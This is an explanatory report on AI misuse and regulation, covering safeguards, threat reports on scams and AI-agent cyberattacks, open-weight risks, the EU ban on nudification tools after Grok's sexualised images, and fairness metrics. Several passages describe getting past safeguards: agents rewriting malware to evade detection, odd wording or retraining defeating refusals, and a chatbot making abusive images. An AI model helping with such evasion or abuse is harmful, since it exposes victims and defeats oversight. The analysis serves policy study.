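A developer wants several layers of protection because each layer can miss some malicious requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusals stop 90% of malicious requests and classifiers stop 80% of the rest, so that 2% get through. Someone who makes 100 separate attempts then has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to 18%.

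A skilled attacker's true chance of success is probably higher because the layers don't fail independently. A request that reads like legitimate security work will look legitimate to both the model and the classifier.

### What the policies forbid

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's current policy dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. The table compares both with the December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and the 2025 policy for Meta's Llama 4, a model anyone can download.

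| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and malware | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Terrorism and child sexual abuse | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sexual content about consenting adults | No general ban | Forbidden | Pornography forbidden | No general ban |
| Political campaigning | Forbidden | Only deception forbidden | Only deception forbidden | Only deception forbidden |

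The four companies agree on serious crime and differ more on lawful activities. A candidate's volunteer who asks for a truthful leaflet breaks OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's, which forbid things like fake endorsements and false information about voting. Anthropic forbids erotic chats, while OpenAI's bans on sexual material cover content involving violence, lack of consent or minors. Anthropic also forbids sustained, needless cruelty towards its models, and OpenAI's policy has no similar rule.

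Companies also differ in the exceptions they allow. Google may allow otherwise forbidden content for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case, and each one covers only the approved use. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. Ordinary customers can't negotiate such terms, so the organisations with the most power over other people can also get the most flexible rules, a problem that is most acute with military customers.

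Some of the rules protect the companies as well as the public. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train other models. OpenAI correctly argues that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, but the rule also holds back competitors. Both companies forbid outsiders from testing their safeguards without permission, which makes it harder for a criminal to claim to be a researcher but also lets each company decide who may check its work.

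OpenAI used to rely more on approving uses in advance. In 2021 its rules barred customers from building tools that wrote tweets, and until late 2022 developers had to register their applications. The company then switched to automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing every product in advance became impractical as the number of customers grew, but monitoring usually catches misuse only after it has started. The November 2026 policy brings back prior approval for police, intelligence and national security work, and for services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models.

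### Fraud

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind studied about 200 media reports of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Most cases took little technical skill, and faking a person's voice, face or identity was among the most common tactics. Journalists favour cases that make a good story, but the companies' own 2026 reports on fraud also describe AI being used to speed up old tricks.

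OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service aimed at men in Indonesia. The scammers paid for social media adverts written with ChatGPT. People who clicked met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It sent them to Telegram, where scammers and automated personas pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". One user asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, including daily reports that estimated how much money they could take from each victim.

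The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. Scammers may exaggerate when they report to their bosses, and the company doesn't see the bank transfers.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. This compares the number of uses, not the harm caused or prevented. A single scam script can reach thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious text message mainly protects themselves. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognises.

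Evidence from outside the companies is scarcer. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) reports on an investigation that found technology from American companies was transforming the scam industry, including in Southeast Asia. This supports the general picture in OpenAI's reports, but not the company's estimate of how often ChatGPT prevents fraud.

### Influence operations

OpenAI rates covert propaganda on the Breakout Scale, which has six levels and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. In 2024, none of the operations it described rose above Category 2, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, OpenAI gave a low Category 3 rating to a Russian campaign built around a supposed expert institute. Most of the campaign's posts got few views, but Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that its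 Telegram channels had around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

In October OpenAI reported its first Category 5 operation, a Russian campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. In the same report it described an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

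The rating covers the whole operation, much of which was carried out by people, so it doesn't show that AI propaganda had become far more effective. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material. They also ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

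OpenAI's interests are clearest in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two groups of accounts, both probably Chinese. One group posted complaints that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI depends on these data centres and benefits if people associate that complaint with foreign propaganda. To its credit, the company acknowledged that the public concern was real, rated the activity at the lowest level and found no sign that it had changed opinion.

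### Cyberattacks

The strongest evidence that AI has changed what criminals can do comes from hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, which was probably Russian state espionage, a hacker targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents tested the hacker's malicious software against security products and rewrote it whenever a product detected it. Defenders normally gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, and this rewriting reduces the time they gain.

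In another case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. The methods were mostly familiar, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* described the hacking cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". Lower costs may make it worthwhile to attack small organisations that once did not justify a skilled hacker's time.

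Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and said they were not typical. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic used a larger sample of 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat from the user, 35 for how much the model could help, and 30 for actual or potential damage.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most hackers used AI for preparation, and 560 of the 832 used it to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but their risk scores were much higher on average.

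Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may come from better detection. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Claude graded the users' technical skill. The ranking of accounts barely changed when they left skill out of the score, which suggests that this part of the method is sound. But nobody outside Anthropic can look for the accounts that its monitors missed.

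None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models. The company says safeguards on those models greatly reduce their ability to do harm. That may be the explanation, but the report would also not include any hackers who used those models undetected.

Threat reports are also biased against the companies that write them, because a developer that investigates misuse and publishes the results looks more dangerous than one that never checks. A regulator that judged companies by their number of published cases would penalise them for investigating and disclosing misuse.

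### Security work and attack work

The dual-use problem is especially hard in cybersecurity because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. To repair a flaw properly, a programmer often has to show that an attack on it works. A model that refuses all requests for help with this leaves defenders worse off, and attackers can still try another model.

Developers mainly try to stop malicious use by giving some people more access than others. OpenAI has run an identity-based scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber since February 2026, and its staged release of GPT-6 Astra followed the same approach. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic added detailed rules against hacking and promised to keep supporting work that strengthens security.

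Restricted access lets AI companies give security teams capabilities that would be reckless to offer to everyone. It suits large firms better than students or volunteer maintainers of free software, who may have no employer to vouch for them. An identity check also can't establish what a customer will do later or whether someone else is using their account. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used someone else's business access for about three weeks.

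Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability. It traced the growth in that ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model got the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

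| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Much of a model's hacking skill seems to come with general programming skill. A developer that wanted a model with no hacking skill might have to accept one that was worse at writing software.

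Moonshot had the more modest aim of not letting an open model extend the limits of what attackers can do. By its own figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. A marginal baseline like this carries the usual danger of risk creep, and Moonshot chose and ran the test itself. Still, it published scores with and without the safeguard, which few developers do, and outsiders can learn more from those scores than from an assurance that a model is safe.

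### What safeguards cost honest users

A safeguard that blocks attackers will also block some people who mean no harm. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules, but that doesn't help a hospital technician who urgently needs to understand a virus on the network.

Account monitoring has a similar problem, because malicious users are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a service's million users are criminals, and a detector flags 90 of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. It will also flag about 1,000 innocent people, so about eleven out of twelve flagged users have done nothing wrong. If the company closed every flagged account automatically, most of the people it shut out would be innocent. It therefore needs people to review the cases, which is slow and expensive, and a way for users to appeal, which OpenAI offers.

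Reviewers also have to read private conversations. OpenAI knows about the scammer's tax question because it could read what he typed. It has the same access to conversations about a divorce or a sexually transmitted infection. OpenAI says it monitors use with privacy safeguards and clear review processes, but users can't easily check this. A journalist in a country with a hostile government may reasonably worry about who else could obtain the records.

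Scanning for misuse is easier to justify for some harms than for others. Few people would object to a company scanning for plans to make a nerve agent, but scanning for political campaigning, which OpenAI also forbids, means monitoring lawful speech.

### Judging misuse from the model alone

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety isn't a property of a model, because a model lacks context about how people will use its answers. An email written for a fraud can be identical to an honest one, and the harm may lie in a link the fraudster adds later. They concluded that many defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters.

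The threat reports largely support this. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, depending mostly on how popular the posting account was. Guru and colleagues gave the maximum risk score to a hacker whose techniques were no more varied than those of dozens of medium-risk users. This hacker stood out because the software built around the model let it carry out long stretches of an attack by itself.

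A refusal may also send a user elsewhere. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of staff and ran Chinese AI models on its own computers.

Some requests, such as one for working ransomware, are harmful whoever makes them. A developer that hosts its model can also compare conversations and link accounts, which gives it information the model lacks. The behavior of an operation with hundreds of staff is a poor guide to how a lone fraudster will respond to a refusal.

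Refusals do the most good where help is hard to find elsewhere, as with biological weapons, and the least where the request is for ordinary text, such as a scam email. A developer's high refusal rate for scam emails therefore shows very little about how much fraud it prevents.

### When anyone can download the model

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it and for what. The developer can't do any of these things with a model that someone has downloaded.

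| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer can close accounts | The developer can sue, if it learns of a breach |
| Training data choices | Effective in part | Effective in part, but others can train the model further |
| Refusals | Effective in part | Others can remove them |
| Automated screening | On every request | Only if the person running the model adds it |
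| Identity checks and account monitoring | Possible | Impossible for the developer |
| Reports to police or companies | From the developer | Mostly from victims and other services |

This explains why Moonshot worked on the training data, one of the few safeguards that users can't simply switch off. Licences are a weaker safeguard because a ransomware gang will ignore their terms. Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

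Kimi K3's built-in safeguards were weak as well. NIST reports that they didn't stop the model from attempting attacks when American and British government testers asked it to. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

That gap probably gives less protection than its size suggests. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal using the public versions has to get past those safeguards. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that often refuses.

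The gap in ability between open and hosted models is also narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute called the resulting danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If the estimate is right, restricting a hosted model's hacking capabilities gives defenders about half a year to repair the flaws it can find, which is valuable only if they have access to the restricted model during that time.

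Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody monitors its users' conversations. Researchers can study a model without asking its maker's permission. Maier reports Moonshot's argument that open access helps teams check old software that rarely gets a security review. The argument is strongest for defenders who couldn't get into a verified-access scheme, and weakest for organisations with nobody to install the fixes.

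Once the weights of a capable model are public, more of the work of stopping misuse falls to banks, email services, software maintainers and the police, who can act whichever model a criminal uses. WhatsApp could spot the Poipet scammers through its own service, and could have done so even if they had written their messages with a downloaded model or by hand.

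## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

AI companies had forbidden sexual deepfakes in their usage policies well before the EU banned some of the systems that make them. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. If the person hasn't agreed to it, it counts as non-consensual intimate material, as do real private pictures that somebody leaks. Child sexual abuse material is a separate legal category, and in the EU it can include AI-generated images of children who don't exist.

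### Who is affected

Most known victims are women and girls. Nobody has a good estimate of the total, because many victims never learn that a picture exists. Public figures are easier to study. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites linked to deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

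That figure covers more than fake pictures. Manipulated sexual images of only eight members were online at the time, all of them women (about 3% of the female members). Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. In other cases a search result remained, but the picture may have been deleted or never existed. The method also misses any picture posted without the person's name, so it reveals little about victims such as school pupils, whose classmates may share the images in private chats.

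Figures for child abuse material need similar care. Euronews (2026) reports that AI-generated imagery has increased by "26.385 percent" since 2024, but the full stop is almost certainly a thousands separator. An increase of about 26,000% fits the records of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. Its analysts identified 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and more than 3,400 in 2025. These counts are more informative than the percentage, which is so large partly because the 2024 count was so small. The counts also depend on how much analysts search and where.

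### Grok

Until recently, making a sexual deepfake usually meant finding a specialised app. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, made it much easier. In late December 2025, users began replying to strangers' photos and telling Grok to put the woman in a bikini or transparent clothes. Grok posted the result publicly under the original photo. xAI's own usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

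The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. From these, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it didn't examine users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many of the people shown had agreed. The New York Times used a narrower category and a shorter period, and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Even by the lower estimate, no small app had made such abuse public on this scale.

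On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies. Five days later it said it had blocked all users from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still got sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the person hadn't consented.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and four days later California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January, and Ireland's data protection regulator followed in February. The European cases relied on laws about online platforms and personal data, which let regulators examine whether X managed its risks or misused someone's photo. Neither law specifically bans selling an undressing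 tool.

### How the ban became law

The EU was already working on a bill that could close that gap, the Digital Omnibus on AI. This package to simplify the AI Act was mostly known for delaying the Act's duties on high-risk systems. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on undressing tools. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal.

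Governments disagreed about whether the ban belonged in the package. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland opposed new prohibitions because they could delay the bill and leave companies less time to prepare. Ireland supported a ban covering both child abuse material and non-consensual images. Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Members voted on all the changes together, so the result doesn't show how many opposed the ban.

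### What the two prohibitions cover

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Each covers placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it.

The prohibition on non-consensual intimate material covers realistic images, video, audio or similar material that a system generates or alters, and that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity without their consent. Material counts as realistic if the body is believable, even in an absurd setting, but not if the body is cartoonish or physically impossible. The prohibition doesn't cover brightening an existing nude photo or changing its background, because neither edit exposes more of the body or changes the sexual act.

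Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation of the sexual content itself. A woman who posts a holiday photo has not agreed to let anyone make a nude version of it, and an actor who agreed to one nude scene has not agreed to others.

The prohibition on child sexual abuse material uses the definition in a 2011 directive. It applies regardless of consent, and the child need not be identifiable or real. It exempts people with a legal right to handle such material under national law, such as police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a model would produce it.

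These rules apply different tests to providers and deployers. A provider breaks them if its system is intended to make the prohibited material. It also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only if it uses a system to make such material on purpose, so generating a nude image by accident is not an offence.

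The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who uses an app to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude therefore probably doesn't break Article 5, although the company that made the app does, so criminal law has to deal with the pupil. Digital Watch's *New Spanish bill targets AI misuse of images and voices* reports that EU rules would require member states to criminalise non-consensual sexual deepfakes by 2027.

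The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower one applies to small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The businesses that exist only to make this material are often small, so an order to shut down matters more to them than the fine.

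### Three products

Suppose a website invites users to upload a photo of a clothed woman and sells them a nude version. The site is intended to produce the prohibited material, so its only real defence is consent. The European Union expects such a provider to have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person pictured, and a box where the user ticks "I have permission" records only the user's claim.

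Such boxes appear to be the main safeguard on the largest sites. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down.

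Mantzarlis also uploaded a photorealistic picture of an invented woman to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is strong evidence of what the sites are for, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and an invented woman can't refuse consent. Grüne (2026), the Austrian Green party, nonetheless announced that none of the tested sites had effective safeguards. Mantzarlis more cautiously suggested that regulators either see how the sites process photos or let testers use real pictures that people have donated.

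Suppose the developer of a general image generator has removed abusive images from the training data, trained the model to refuse abusive requests, and added a filter that checks every picture before the user sees it. A user still gets past these safeguards with an oddly worded request and makes a nude picture of an actress. The developer has not automatically broken the law. Its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable tricks. But once someone reports the trick, the developer has to respond. If the same wording still works three months later, the developer will struggle to argue that it corrected the misuse.

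A third company offers the same generator without the refusals or the filter, and relies instead on terms of service that forbid nude pictures of real people. Anyone can get such pictures by asking for them, so the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. The company is therefore in breach, even though it never intended the model to be used this way. A clothing shop that uses the generator for its catalogue has done nothing wrong, because a deployer may use a poorly protected system for lawful purposes.

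Responsibility is harder to assign for models that people can download. If a downloaded model undresses people on request, its developer faces the same test as the third company. If it does so only after someone has retrained it, the retraining is probably a significant technical change, which shifts responsibility to whoever offers the altered version. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. The sites are responsible for their own service, but whether Alibaba is also responsible depends on how much they had to change the model.

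In January 2026, Grok looked most like the third company's generator, but the EU's new ban would not have covered much of what it produced. The ban excludes partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible, so it does not cover an ordinary bikini picture of an adult, however humiliating. Grok's images of people in transparent clothing would have been easier to prosecute.

### Removing images after publication

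The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, deals with images rather than the systems that make them. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image, whether real or a convincing fake. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

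UK law covers more stages. A 2025 statute made it a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Shultz and colleagues report that platforms must now remove AI-generated images within 48 hours, as in the US. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* also mentions recent legislation on undressing tools. Ofcom also planned to recommend that some platforms use hash matching, which turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and checks new uploads for it. A new deepfake has no fingerprint on the list, so hash matching can detect it only after someone has reported it.

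| | EU ban | US Take It Down Act | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Companies that supply AI systems, and deployers | People who publish images, and platforms | People who create or share images, and platforms |
| Can apply before an image exists | Yes | Only to threats to publish | Yes, to requests and tools |
| Fixed deadline for removal | No | 48 hours | 48 hours |

A removal duty helps a victim whichever tool made the picture, including one that somebody runs at home. But the victim has to find the picture first, and others may have copied it by then. The EU's approach can prevent the picture from being made, but Shultz and colleagues found no fixed deadline for removal in the EU's platform law, its data protection law or the Omnibus. A victim in the EU therefore has a weaker claim to quick removal than one in the US.

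The EU is also using its platform law to press the companies that help users find these tools. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. That may work faster than pursuing each site, especially one based outside the EU. National enforcement was not fully ready. The Austrian Greens said their country had not yet named a responsible authority.

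### Is the safeguard standard too vague?

Developers have no fixed threshold for how effective their filters must be. In a hypothetical case, if people ask an image generator for a million prohibited pictures in a year and it blocks 99.9% of the requests, it still produces 1,000. Lawyers could disagree about whether that is a sufficient reduction or a failure to "reliably prevent" the abuse. The Commission's guidelines might settle the question, but it published them only as a draft on the day the ban began, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

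A vaguely worded ban could also restrict lawful images. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Addition to the AI Act*, supported a ban but wanted it drafted carefully to avoid covering legitimate uses. Because a developer risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover for allowing one illegal picture but only annoys customers by refusing lawful ones, it may block a medical illustrator or an adult performer editing her own pictures.

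The EU replies that the ban is narrow. It excludes nudity that shows no identifiable person, unrealistic art, and anything the person shown has consented to. It also permits medical uses, including emergency treatment of an unconscious patient. For systems not meant to make the prohibited material, it requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures. A fixed technical standard would soon be out of date, and criminals would know exactly what to get around.

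This is a good answer to the charge that the ban itself covers too much, but a weaker one to the concern about excessive caution, because the exceptions allow developers to produce lawful nudity without requiring them to. A filter also can't reliably tell whether a realistic face belongs to a real person, so the simplest way to comply is to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photo. Few people have a good reason to want that feature, and those who do can use ordinary editing software. The loss would be more serious if developers also blocked health information or paintings.

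### Why the EU banned a harm that kills few people

The Frontier Model Forum's test and California's SB 53 do not count fake nudes, even three million of them, because each is too small an event on its own. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has no casualty threshold, so one victim is enough for a breach. It covers practices that the EU considers particularly harmful and abusive and that violate fundamental rights. For fake nudes, the EU cited dignity, privacy and lasting psychological harm, and the large numbers strengthened its argument.

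The decision also depended on how much legitimate use a ban would prevent. An app that makes fake nude images of strangers has almost none, so little is lost by banning it. A general model that might help someone make a biological weapon also helps doctors, students and chemists, which is a reason to require testing and safeguards before considering a ban. The EU treated image generators similarly, banning them only if they lack adequate safeguards. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* accurately describes the measure as a conditional ban.

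Sexual deepfakes are also easier to recognise than most other misuse. It is often unclear from a hacking request whether the purpose is criminal, but a nude picture made from a stranger's holiday photo is itself the harm, and a filter can check for it before the user receives anything. The ban applies to image models of any size, so developers now have to guard against sexual deepfakes even if the code of practice doesn't lead them to.

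## How fairness is defined and measured

Nobody can recognise discrimination from a single rejection letter the way a filter can recognise a fake nude from a single picture. Unfair treatment usually becomes visible only when someone compares how a system treats many people from different groups, and researchers disagree about what to compare.

Unfair AI systems can cause allocative or representational harm. An allocative harm is an unfair share of jobs, loans, liberty or other goods. A representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, as when an image generator draws every surgeon as a man. One kind of harm can lead to the other. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American English, and that the errors can end up in official court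 transcripts. A transcript that makes a witness sound confused misrepresents the witness, and it may also cause someone to lose their case.

Allocative harms are easier to count because they involve a decision about each person. Researchers wrote most formal definitions of fairness for such decisions.

### Three measures of a fair decision

Suppose a bank uses a program to flag loan applicants who would fail to repay, and refuses everyone it flags. To check whether the program treats groups A and B fairly, the bank could use any of three common measures. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines them for criminal risk scores, but they work for any yes-or-no decision. In the formulas, P(x | y) is the share of people described by y for whom x is true.

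- Demographic parity: the program flags the same share of each group.
  P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)
- Equal error rates: among people who would repay, the program wrongly flags the same share of each group (the false positive rate). Among people who would not repay, it misses the same share of each group (the miss rate, or false negative rate).
  P(flagged | would repay, A) = P(flagged | would repay, B)
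  P(not flagged | would not repay, A) = P(not flagged | would not repay, B)
- Equal predictive value: a flag is right equally often in each group.
  P(would not repay | flagged, A) = P(would not repay | flagged, B)

The bank can check demographic parity from its own decisions. To check the other two, it has to know who would have repaid. It never learns this about people it refused, so it has to test the program on past customers who got loans, who may differ from the people it turned away.

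American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rough version of demographic parity, to assess hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 45/60, or 75%, which is below the threshold.

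The result depends on whether the employer compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. An employer that accepts 96% of men and 90% of women passes easily, with a ratio of 94%, yet it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. The rule's official status is also in doubt. The National Law Review reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, planned final action in November 2026 to rescind its guidelines containing the rule.

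### Why the measures conflict

Suppose, using invented numbers, that groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants, and that 50% of group A and 20% of group B would fail to repay. These percentages are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the program misses 20% of the people who would fail to repay, and 80% of its flags are correct. The program treats the groups alike on these two measures, but it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in group A who would repay (20%), compared with 40 of the 800 in group B (5%).

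| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, correctly flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags, of which 80% are correct | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable applicant from group A is four times as likely as one from group B to be wrongly denied a loan. The program flags more applicants in group A because more people there fail to repay. One flag in five is wrong in both groups, so group A has more wrongly flagged applicants, and it also has fewer reliable applicants overall.

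Chouldechova gives the general formula. In it, p is the base rate, PPV is the predictive value, FNR is the miss rate and FPR is the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula expresses the same calculation as the table. The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group flagged wrongly, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the share of people who would have repaid but were flagged. This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If both groups have the same predictive value and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ. The only useful exception is a program that never flags anyone wrongly.

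Even that program fails demographic parity. The share of a group that a program flags is p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, so if FNR and PPV are equal across groups, the program flags a larger share of the group with the higher base rate, p. A program that made no mistakes would refuse 50% of group A and 20% of group B. It would fail by the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule, because it would approve 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 62.5%.

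The bank can equalise any one measure, but then another gets worse. Suppose it raises the false positive rate in group B to 20% and keeps the miss rates as they are. It then flags 160 people in group B correctly and 160 reliable people wrongly, so only 50% of flags in group B are correct, compared with 80% in group A. If it instead flags 500 people in each group, at least 300 of those flagged in group B would have repaid.

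Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for programs that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition is calibration, which means that among people given a 30% risk, about 30% in each group should turn out to have the outcome. The other two conditions resemble equal error rates. People who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't.

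A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires one of these to hold approximately. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the program with a committee of experienced loan officers wouldn't avoid the problem.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this work responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and checked whether police arrested them for a new crime within two years. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism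 Algorithm*, which treats scores of 5 and above as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
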